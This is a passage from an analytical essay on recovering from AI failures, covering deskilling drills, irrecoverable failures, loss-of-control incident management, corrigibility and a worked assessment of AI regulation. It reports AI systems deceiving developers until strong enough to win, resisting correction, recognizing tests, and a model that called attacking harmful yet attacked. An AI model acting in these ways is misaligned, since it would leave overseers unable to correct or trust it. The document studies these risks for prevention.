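It is also uncertain how well such practice works. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. It might have fallen further if they had used AI every day, but alternating evidently did not guarantee that they kept their old standard. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

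Simulators let people practice without putting anyone at risk. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but people need a realistic and therefore expensive one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

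Google used a harsher method on its own engineers, who had come to depend too heavily on a service called Chubby. Chubby helps programs on many computers agree on which of them may do a particular task. It failed so rarely that engineers built other services assuming it would always be available, and those services broke when it did fail. Google therefore began taking Chubby offline on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. These planned outages expose new dependencies soon after engineers create them, at a time when engineers are ready and can end the outage.

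The reliability target limits how long a planned outage can last. A target of 99.95%, which Google had for its Compute Engine service, allows about 66 minutes of downtime a quarter. Google's experience concerns dependence between computer programs, so it provides little evidence about whether people keep their skills. Planned outages would also be unsuitable for a service whose absence could injure someone within minutes.

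Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A planned outage avoids most of that problem if staff can clearly see that the AI is off, but feeding them false answers during real work would still risk losing their trust.

Manual backups cost the most because someone has to pay for staff, forms and upkeep that normally bring in no money. A simpler automatic backup may be cheaper. Shelby suggests the bank in the payments example could keep its old rules up to date and ready to run. These rules would catch fewer suspicious payments than the model but take little skill to operate.

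### Which skills are worth keeping?

Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand. The same may be true of many tasks that people now give to AI, and making staff practice all of them would waste much of the time the AI saves.

The comparison with calculators holds only partly, because a broken calculator is easy to replace and doesn't disable the others, while an AI service can fail for all its users on the same day. Another precedent is the corn blight of 1970, after which seed companies went back to removing male flowers by hand. Nobody had needed to stay in practice, because new workers can learn the job quickly.

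This suggests a rule. An organization should keep a skill in practice only if it answers yes to all four of these questions:

1. **Does the function have to resume before the AI is likely to be back?** Drafting a newsletter can wait a week, but emergency dispatch can't.
2. **Would a person be fast enough?** Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
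3. **Is there no independent substitute?** A tested second model may make the human skill unnecessary, unless the two are likely to fail together.
4. **Would relearning take longer than the function can wait?** If staff can learn the job from a written guide in an hour, the organization should keep the guide.

The skill also has to be worth its cost. Suppose a long outage happens once every five years and does $2 million of harm, or $500,000 if staff can do the work by hand. The skill then saves an average of $300,000 a year, which justifies spending $100,000 a year on practice. If the AI improves until such an outage happens only once every 20 years, the saving falls to $75,000 a year, less than the practice costs. Bainbridge was right that operators of a very reliable system need more training to stay competent, but if the system is reliable enough, that training can cost more than it saves.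 Practice is still worthwhile when an outage would be so harmful that even a small chance of it justifies the expense.

An organization can keep a skill by keeping only some of its people in practice. If a hospital must arrange 60 urgent appointments a day and one person can arrange 20 by hand, it needs three practiced people on duty and enough others to cover nights, holidays and illness. It should also keep a few more who can tell when the AI's schedules don't make sense.

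### A drill that times the whole recovery

The organization needs a separate drill to check whether ordinary staff can keep the service going without the AI, because testing whether safeguards block the repair team doesn't show this. It first decides what counts as working again, including how much work staff must get through and how many errors are acceptable. It then measures all times from when the failure starts, even if nobody has noticed it yet.

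In this invented drill, a hospital runs a copy of its AI scheduler on last month's requests, so mistakes can't affect patients. At 9:00 the organizer makes the copy underestimate how long operations take.

| Time | Event | Stage that has just ended | Length of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | A clerk reports that operating rooms are double-booked | Noticing | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 11:00 | The supervisor switches the scheduler off | Deciding | 30 minutes |
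| 11:45 | Staff have the paper forms and the list of rooms | Preparing | 45 minutes |
| 2:00 | Urgent appointments reach the required rate with few errors | Getting up to speed | 2 hours 15 minutes |

The recovery time is five hours. If the drill had begun with an announcement that the AI was down, it would have skipped the first two stages and measured only three hours. A real recovery may take longer than five hours, because people who know they are in a drill look harder for mistakes.

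The drill should use whichever staff are normally on duty, and the organizer should record results for experienced and newer staff separately. If the experienced staff have become slower since the last drill, they need practice. If only the newer staff are slow, the hospital has to teach them the job.

A comparison group makes the result easier to interpret. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered for August 2026, describes a firm that removed its developers' AI tools without warning. Each developer learned only at first login which experimental condition they were in. A hospital could likewise assign clerks at random to handle the same requests with or without the scheduler. The difference between the groups would then reflect the loss of the AI rather than an unusually hard set of requests.

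Short drills also miss the backlog. If 100 requests arrive each day and staff can handle 60 by hand, 200 are waiting after five days. When the AI returns and can process 120 a day, it needs another ten days to clear them. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion article in a trade magazine, suggests asking what thirty days without AI would reveal about an organization. Few organizations could run a drill that long, but they can measure the daily shortfall in one full day of manual work and use it to calculate the backlog and recovery time for a longer outage. They should also allow for fatigue, since people may not keep up the pace of a one-day drill for a month.

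## Separate out the failures that allow no recovery

Drills, reserves and backup models can't help people recover from an AI failure that kills everyone or leaves people permanently unable to control AI. The possibility of such a failure is the strongest argument for prevention, and it can justify a measure that does badly on every other check.

An *irrecoverable failure* is one after which people can't restore the earlier state or regain control over AI. Many permanent harms, such as a leak of medical records, are small enough that an assessor can add them up with recoverable ones. A failure that ends all human life or human control needs its own calculation, and no record of past cases shows how likely it is.

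### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, set out the best-known version of this argument in 2022. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, alignment has to work on the "first critical try". The reasoning has four steps:

1. Above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems, because people survive them. Nobody would be left to learn from a failure above that level.
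3. What developers learn from weaker systems must therefore still hold for a stronger system in more dangerous conditions.
4. Much of it may not. Some problems may first appear at high ability, or return after a fix that worked on weaker systems. An AI that can deceive its developers may behave well until it is strong enough to win.

Yudkowsky also thinks time is limited, because he expects five other developers to reach the dangerous level within two years of the first. He accepts that developers can help by provoking the later problems early in a laboratory, provided they foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

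*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem to space missions. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in November 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

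NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidizer vapor had probably leaked past a valve during its 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had earlier probes to learn from and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce those 11 months. Yudkowsky expects the step from testable AI to superintelligence to be much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space.

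### Failures that people can catch in time

A try can be critical without being likely to fail. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water, which is a critical try with respect to whether the water is poisoned. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working beforehand in safer conditions that are similar enough. They can also learn from AI failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching a model that tries to take over.

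Several AI researchers expect such opportunities. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay collects statements from Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks, who thinks AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

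Yudkowsky doubts that people can learn enough from weaker systems, though he doesn't deny that they can learn something. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what they learn will carry over to stronger systems. Space missions can't settle this, because each side can choose the missions that support its view.

The record of AI so far doesn't settle it either. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, replies that experience with AI doesn't suggest such a threshold. But a good record is weak evidence against the ladder, because every rung below the top would seem safe. It isn't evidence for the ladder either, since we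 would expect the same record if no rung explodes.

The incidents of July 2026 give Marks some support, because people could still stop the AI agents and study what happened. But warnings like these may become rarer as models get better at recognizing tests.

Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to the moment when AI first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This could take four forms:

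| What could overpower humanity | How people might avoid this |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs working together | Depend less on AIs to restrain one another, and limit their ability to coordinate |
| Many AIs seeking power separately within a short time | Hard to avoid, because the AIs don't need to communicate |
| Many AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

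Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever do this. The second form is harder to avoid, because restraining one very powerful AI may require other powerful AIs, which could then join it.

Whether a safety measure helps can depend on how many AIs it would take to cause an unrecoverable failure. If one AI could do it alone, the risk depends on the least safe AI, so limiting the number of developers helps. If it would take many AIs, a monoculture may add to the danger, because copies of the same model would probably share any tendency to seek power.

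*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that if people can find and fix alignment problems by trial and error, they will probably survive, so work to prevent extinction should still focus on the cases where they can't. This assumes that developers will keep finding and fixing the problems that trial and error can solve.

### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Even a failure that could end in extinction has to get through several stages first. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defense. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. Their "resilience" is therefore much narrower than the usual meaning. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

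**p = c × g × e**

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* the chance that it leads to extinction if it becomes global.

Suppose, with invented values, that *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, so the probability of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three factors halves that probability. Subtracting five percentage points, however, would halve *c*, reduce *g* by a quarter and eliminate *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given amount of money.

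This usually favors spending on every layer, because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $1 million and the second costs another $2 million. Someone with $3 million could halve *c* twice and reduce the risk to a quarter, or halve each of the three factors once and reduce it to an eighth. The advice applies to fairly large budgets, and it has exceptions. For example, a large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so spending on the middle layer would do little good.

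A hostile AI may be another exception. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate actor can anticipate people's survival plans and work against them. Shelters and food stores would then lower *e* much less than they would after an asteroid impact, so protection would depend more on the first two layers.

The formula can also be applied to trade-offs between layers, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model them. If a measure halves the chance that a catastrophe starts but doubles the chance that it becomes global, the overall risk stays the same. The break-even condition is the same as for ordinary failures, with *g* × *e* in place of harm per failure.

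Recoverable failures can weaken the layers. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The congestion forced planes to taxi on the same runway they used for takeoff. Similarly, a long AI outage could leave a government too busy to deal with a more dangerous failure. Recovering well from ordinary failures therefore helps prevent irrecoverable ones.

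### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Whether a failure allows recovery can depend on what people did beforehand. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* starts from a definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which people have lost control when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher treats these as two classes that need different preparation:

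- If regaining control is **extremely costly**, people need plans to contain the AI, remove the threat and rebuild.
- If it is **impossible**, such plans are useless. People have to act earlier, so that the same event would leave them able to recover.

The second class doesn't always mean extinction. People might survive with no say over their future.

Gruetzemacher's main claim is that preparation can move cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly". He argues that if people build systems around physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome, they don't have to outsmart a superintelligent AI. For example, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that people control and that nobody can override over a network. Robots could have a hardware check that stops them unless they regularly receive authorization from equipment under human control.

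Some failures could become unrecoverable without any AI being hostile. Gruetzemacher counts it as a loss of control if people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to survive without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off. A society where enough people keep practicing those skills would face a difficult transition if it turned the AI off, but one that has lost them may be unable to recover.

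The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real loss of control. It also requires experts to list everything that must remain true for recovery to be possible, and a clever adversary needs only one item they missed. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that compiling the list would take a large and continuing effort, that it is unclear who could run that effort, and that many of the measures may achieve little unless most countries adopt them. The adversary could also still persuade or deceive the people in charge. His proposals would make a takeover harder and less certain to succeed, which is valuable even if some takeovers remain impossible to reverse.

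### Who would order the shutdown?

Containing an AI could mean switching off computers, networks or even power that people need to live. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are unlikely to order this unless they believe society can survive it. Stores of food and medicine, and hospitals that can run without the network, would therefore reduce the risk from AI even though they don't affect any AI system directly.

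Suppose an uncontained AI would do 500 units of harm and a shutdown would reliably stop it. If the shutdown does 200 units of harm, ordering it makes sense only once officials think the danger is at least 40% likely to be real (200 ÷ 500). If preparation reduces the harm from a shutdown to 30 units, that threshold falls to 6%. Officials could then act much earlier, when the AI might be easier to contain.

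Acting at 6% confidence also means most shutdowns would be false alarms. This is acceptable for small, reversible steps, but Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence before anyone orders the widest shutdowns, which could affect food, water and medical care for billions of people. Such evidence might not arrive in time. A government could also misuse a shutdown power against its opponents, especially if it had become easy to use.

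Gruetzemacher would make some of the milder measures automatic, like the trading halts on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Automatic measures suit accidents in which AI systems interact faster than people can follow. They don't depend on a leader having the courage to act, so preparation for the consequences matters mainly for shutdowns that somebody has to order.

Restoring the networks while the AI still has copies somewhere could undo all of this. The preparations therefore have to last through both the shutdown and the search for those copies, and pressure to restart will grow as supplies run down.

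### How bad does the failure have to be?

An assessor can now compare recoverable and irrecoverable harm. Suppose a measure makes ordinary failures harder to repair, which adds 0.5 units of recoverable harm a year. It also cuts the yearly chance of an irrecoverable failure by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. The measure is worthwhile if

**0.001 × harm of the irrecoverable failure > 0.5**

so the failure has to cost more than 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500 units. Put another way, the measure would prevent one such failure every 1,000 years on average and cause 500 units of recoverable harm in that time.

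The threshold rises as the benefit shrinks:

| Cut in the yearly chance of irrecoverable failure | The measure is worthwhile if that failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 500 units |
| 0.01 percentage points | 5,000 units |
| 0.001 percentage points | 50,000 units |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 500,000 units |

Whether these thresholds are high depends on the unit. If one unit is as bad as 1,000 deaths, 500 units is as bad as 500,000 deaths and 500,000 units is as bad as 500 million. A failure that killed all eight billion people would exceed every threshold in the table, and by far more if future generations count too. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody is much harder to value, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it passes even the first threshold.

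The comparison can guide decisions only if the harm of extinction is treated as finite, though possibly enormous. If the harm were infinite, any measure that reduced the chance of extinction at all, even by one in a trillion, would justify any amount of ordinary harm. Two opposite measures could each be justified this way if someone could describe how each might help.

### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

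No one can measure a yearly chance of 0.1%, let alone a change in it, for something that has never happened. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a survey of scenarios that could lead to an irreversible collapse of civilization, with probabilities from 0.00003% to 5%. That range covers different scenarios, but experts also disagree widely about AI alone. Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain that everyone will die on the current path. A Lawfare review of his book with Soares finds that the risk depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

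A measure can't cut the yearly chance of an unrecoverable failure by 0.1 percentage points unless that chance is at least 0.1%, or about 3% over 30 years. Anyone who thinks the risk is far lower should not accept a claimed benefit of that size.

People who disagree about the size of the risk can still reach the same decision. Suppose two assessors agree that a measure would reduce the risk by a tenth, but one puts the risk at 1% a year and the other at 0.001%. Their thresholds are 500 and 500,000 units. If a unit is as bad as 1,000 deaths, the higher threshold is equivalent to 500 million deaths, so both should accept the measure if the failure is human extinction.

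They could still be wrong about whether the measure reduces the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by driving development into secrecy. The expected reduction is then only 0.02 points, which raises the threshold from 500 to 2,500 units. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, and no amount of harm from extinction can justify the measure. An assessor should therefore spend more effort on how a measure might backfire than on estimating the risk more precisely.

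### AI that accepts correction

Some measures avoid the trade-off because they both prevent failures and help people recover from them. One is making an AI *correctable*, which means that people can find its faults, change it or switch it off without it resisting. This makes a permanent loss of control less likely and also lets people repair ordinary failures. For example, OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 because nothing about the model prevented it.

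Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, rests on a similar idea. It argues that humanity has to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to powerful AI, but doesn't have to get everything right. It says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period. Anthropic wants this because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing, including the model. People can recover from such a mistake if they are still able to correct the model.

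Training models to accept correction doesn't remove Yudkowsky's problem, because the training can fail, and the failure might become visible only when a powerful model first refuses correction. A model's own account of how it would behave isn't enough evidence that the training worked, since Claude Mythos 5 often said that attacking would be harmful and attacked anyway. Developers therefore need ways to switch a model off without its cooperation. Changes to the correction mechanism itself deserve the most caution and an independent way to undo them, because a bad change can prevent further corrections, as happened when the Viking 1 engineers sent a correction that broke the lander's antenna.

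Making a model correctable also does not settle who should correct it. A model that accepts every change from whoever controls it would accept changes from a thief or a dictator too. Anthropic's word "appropriate" is meant to exclude such cases, but a model could misjudge which oversight is appropriate. Requiring several independent people to approve major changes reduces the danger without leaving the decision to the model, though it slows urgent repairs.

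### When control itself can't be undone

Very tight control over AI could itself become an irrecoverable failure through *lock-in*, in which a mistaken policy or the power of a small group becomes so well protected that nobody can change it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include a version of this among the risks of extinction. A society that adopts a structure too rigid to adapt may survive for centuries and then fail to meet some later danger.

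The strictest proposals show how this might happen. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and threaten to bomb data centers to enforce the rules. Such an authority might prevent a disaster, but it could also use the danger of AI to justify keeping its powers after the danger had passed. The ban on research could also prevent discoveries that would show the rules were wrong.

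In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the book's approach as closer to putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket, and says he would rather give society more options. The reply makes the same complaint about racing to build superintelligence, which its author thinks has at least a 10% chance of ruining the world. Both complaints have some force, but governments can, at least in principle, repeal an unnecessary ban on superintelligence, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. A ban loses this advantage if the people who enforce it become impossible to remove.

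Loose control can also lead to failures that allow no recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor favor wide access to AI but concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. So an assessor can't avoid this risk by choosing the policy that sounds more flexible.

Lock-in should be counted with the other irrecoverable failures, because ordinary recovery can't reduce it. Suppose the measure that cuts the yearly chance of losing control by 0.1 percentage points also adds 0.1 points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, which would be half as bad as losing control. The net benefit then equals a cut of 0.05 points, so the threshold doubles to 1,000 units. If the measure adds 0.2 points instead, the benefit disappears.

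The design of the measure can lower that extra risk. An emergency power can be set to expire unless a legislature renews it, and a body that doesn't run the controls can have the authority to end them. Governments can also let some independent researchers keep working under supervision, so that people outside the authority can still tell whether the rules make sense. Gruetzemacher similarly holds that restoring infrastructure after a loss of control isn't enough if the recovery concentrates power or closes off future choices.

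These protections can weaken prevention. If a ban expires every two years, a government that wants to build a dangerous AI can wait for it to lapse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma," because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. If the danger is severe and the evidence is slow to arrive, a scheduled review is better than automatic expiry, but the reviewers need to be independent of the authority and able to replace its leaders as well as its rules.

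## Assess a proposal from start to end

The checks can give opposite results, so an assessor has to combine them. A hypothetical law with three parts can serve as an example: the government must approve every advanced AI model before its release, only a few licensed companies may supply such models, and a central authority can order any model off the market.

Parts of this law resemble real proposals. In early December 2026, Congress had three proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none yet law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

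| Part of the hypothetical law | Closest real provision |
|---|---|
| Approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. |
| A few licensed providers | No direct counterpart. The MONITOR Act would license models, and the FRONTIER Act would license the outside organizations that check developers. |
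| Power to withdraw models | All three proposals have some version of it. |

The limit to a few providers is therefore an assumption. A costly approval process might drive smaller developers out of the market, but a law could require approval without limiting the number of providers.

The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she revised in November, describes the withdrawal power in the most detail. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

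The government has already used similar powers without a new law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center, a progressive policy institute, accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress.

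### How much worse does each failure become?

Suppose that without the law there is one recoverable failure a year, in which customers lose a model for two days, and that it causes 4 units of harm. With the law there are 0.3 recoverable failures a year, and the average one causes *m* times as much harm, or 4*m* units. The yearly harm from recoverable failures is the same with or without the law when 0.3 × 4*m* = 4, or *m* ≈ 3.3.

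The earlier checks supply the parts of *m*. All the values here are invented.

| Check | Assumption | Harm per failure multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Are only the small failures being stopped? | Approval tests catch slightly more mild failures than severe ones | 1.25 |
| Does a good record use up the spare margin? | Customers keep the same reserves | 1 |
| Would the systems fail together? | With fewer providers, each failure hits twice as many services | 2 |
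| What do central control and safeguards do to repair? | A corrected model waits two days for approval, so repair takes four days instead of two | 2 |
| Can people still work without the AI? | Staff are as able as before | 1 |

Multiplying these gives *m* = 5. With the law, recoverable harm is then 0.3 × 20 = 6 units a year, 2 more than without it, even though failures are 70% rarer.

Suppression bias alone can't push *m* above 3.3, so it can't fully explain a value of 5. Anyone who claims a value above 3.3 is claiming that the law makes the remaining failures worse, and should be able to explain how. In this example, the law makes them worse by increasing the number of services hit and adding a wait for approval.

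### Which assumption reverses the verdict?

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Changed assumption | *m* | Harm per year | Compared with no law | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 2 more | |
| The law stops mild and severe failures equally | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 more | Severe incidents counted separately |
| Each failure hits no more services than before | 2.5 | 3 | 1 less | Tests of how often systems fail together |
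| Corrections don't wait for approval | 2.5 | 3 | 1 less | The text of the law, then a timed repair |
| Failures fall by 85% instead of 70% | 5 | 3 | 1 less | Failures with the safeguard switched off in a sealed test |
| Harm grows with the square of duration | 10 | 12 | 8 more | How long customers can manage without the model |
| Corrections wait 12 days, as the broad launch of GPT-5.6 did | 17.5 | 21 | 17 more | Approval times so far |

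The question about corrections is the easiest to answer, because it mostly requires reading the bill, and its answer has the largest effect. GPT-5.6 was a new model, and a correction might get through much faster. But if the law doesn't distinguish corrections from new models, the official in charge decides whether it does.

The law's effect on how often systems fail together is harder to establish, because customers might have ended up with the same few providers without it. If they would have, the law didn't cause that concentration, and the assessor should set this factor back to 1.

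### Adding the failures that allow no recovery

The law might still be worthwhile at *m* = 5 if it also prevents irrecoverable failures. If it cuts their yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, the threshold is 2 ÷ 0.001 = 2,000 units, so the law is worthwhile if such a failure would cause a loss greater than that.

If one unit is $1 billion of damage, an ordinary failure without the law costs $4 billion, somewhat less than Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, and the threshold is $2 trillion. If we value each life at $1 million, a failure that killed all eight billion people would cost eight million units. The law would then only need to lower the yearly chance of extinction by one in four million, so the question is whether it lowers that chance at all.

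An assessor shouldn't infer that benefit from the bills' wording. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Society can recover from most events of that size, though they are terrible for the victims. A law could prevent several of them without changing the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control.

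In the same text, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. Magnitude could include recovery time, but the definition doesn't mention recovery.

### Revising the law to serve both aims

Five additions could keep most of the preventive benefit and make the remaining failures easier to repair. The effects and costs below are also invented, and each row includes the measures in the rows above it.

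| Measure added | Assumed effect | Harm left per year | Yearly cost of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | | 6.0 | |
| Tested rollback that needs no new approval | Repair takes two days instead of four | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Staged release | Each failure hits 20% fewer services | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Automatic circuit breakers | Harm per failure falls by a sixth | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Independent fallback model | Harm per failure falls by a quarter | 1.5 | 0.4 |
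| Incident reporting | Failures become 20% rarer | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Under the revised law, harm is 1.2 units and running the law costs 1 unit, for a total of 2.2. That is less than the 4 units without any law, so the law would be worth having even for someone who gives no weight to extinction.

The order of the rows affects how useful each measure looks. The fallback model saves only 0.5 units here, barely more than its cost, because the measures above it already removed most of the harm. If customers had adopted it first, it would have saved 1.5 units. An assessor who adds up what each measure would save on its own will therefore overestimate the total savings.

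**Tested rollback** means returning to the previous version by a procedure people have already practiced. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, which shows that a provider can do this for hundreds of millions of users. The provider must keep the old version ready to run and, under an approval law, needs permission in advance to return to any version the government has already approved. Returning to an old version can be dangerous if someone has found a serious flaw in it since its approval, so the authority should be able to withdraw that permission for particular versions.

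**Staged release** would have limited the CrowdStrike outage. If the company had sent its faulty update to 5% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 425,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Each stage has to last longer than a fault takes to show, which would have meant a few hours for CrowdStrike's update and several days for the flattery in GPT-4o. Staging also delays improvements, including security fixes. The evidence for staging comes from incidents like these rather than measurements. Staging doesn't protect against a disaster that a single user with the new model could cause.

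**Automatic circuit breakers** stop a model or cut its permissions when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when an agent contacts a computer outside its test environment. They save the time people would need to notice a problem and decide what to do. The evidence for them is mixed. In 2021, a safeguard of this kind took Facebook's working name servers offline everywhere at once. A breaker should therefore act on one region or group of users at a time, unless a single running copy of the model could cause the harm. The main drawback is false alarms, which an attacker might learn to trigger.

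Somebody also has to write down the limits that trigger emergency action. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power covers models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from Bureau of AI, objects that this standard requires judgment rather than measurement, and that whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure. It recommends naming observable events beforehand, along with a decision-maker and a deputy. But a dangerous model might stay just inside fixed limits, so the authority probably needs both fixed limits and room for judgment.

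**An independent fallback model** lets customers keep working when their main model is unavailable. The best evidence is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 when the hosted models refused its requests, although few organizations are as well equipped as Hugging Face. A fallback requires a second contract and regular testing, and it usually performs somewhat worse than the main model. An order against the main model should not automatically remove the fallback too.

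The table understates its value because it omits withdrawals that the government itself orders, which for a customer are failures like any other. In this example, an outage costs 4 units a day under the law, so a 90-day order would cost up to 360 units if nobody had a substitute. Even one such order a century would add an average of 3.6 units a year, compared with 0.04 if customers could switch within a day. Most customers would find a substitute within 90 days without preparing, so the true figure is between these two. Bureau of AI is still right to tell companies to ask what they would do if an order removed their provider's model.

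Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. Customers could therefore lose access to a model long before those other measures took effect. If a legislature wants the emergency power to start early, it should make the arrangements for rollback and fallback start at the same time.

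**Incident reporting** takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, but has few other drawbacks. It works more slowly than the other four, because a report helps only when someone uses it to remove a cause of failure. Commercial aviation has the longest record of using reports this way.

### Why aviation kept learning

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines could still respond when something went wrong. In January 2024, a Japan Airlines jet hit a coast guard plane on a runway in Tokyo and burned out. All 379 people on the jet escaped, though five of the six on the smaller plane died.

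This is partly because aviation found a way to learn from failures that hurt nobody. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential system for reporting such events. It is run by NASA, not the agency that punishes pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

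Engineers also learned from near misses how backups fail together. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. Every engine lost its oil during the flight, but the crew restarted one and landed with nobody hurt. Rules for long flights over water now discourage having the same mechanic do the same job on more than one engine during a single maintenance visit.

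Aviation regulators worked on surviving crashes separately from preventing them. Before a large new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The rule applies however rarely the aircraft is likely to crash. Similarly, road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* partly credits seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which make a crash less likely to kill.

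Central withdrawal has worked in aviation when airlines had something else to fly. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, governments grounded the model for many months. Airlines canceled many flights, but fewer than 400 of these planes were in service and most other aircraft kept flying. If nearly all airliners had been the same model, regulators would have faced a much harder choice. Aviation's response was also flawed, since regulators waited for a second crash before grounding the model.

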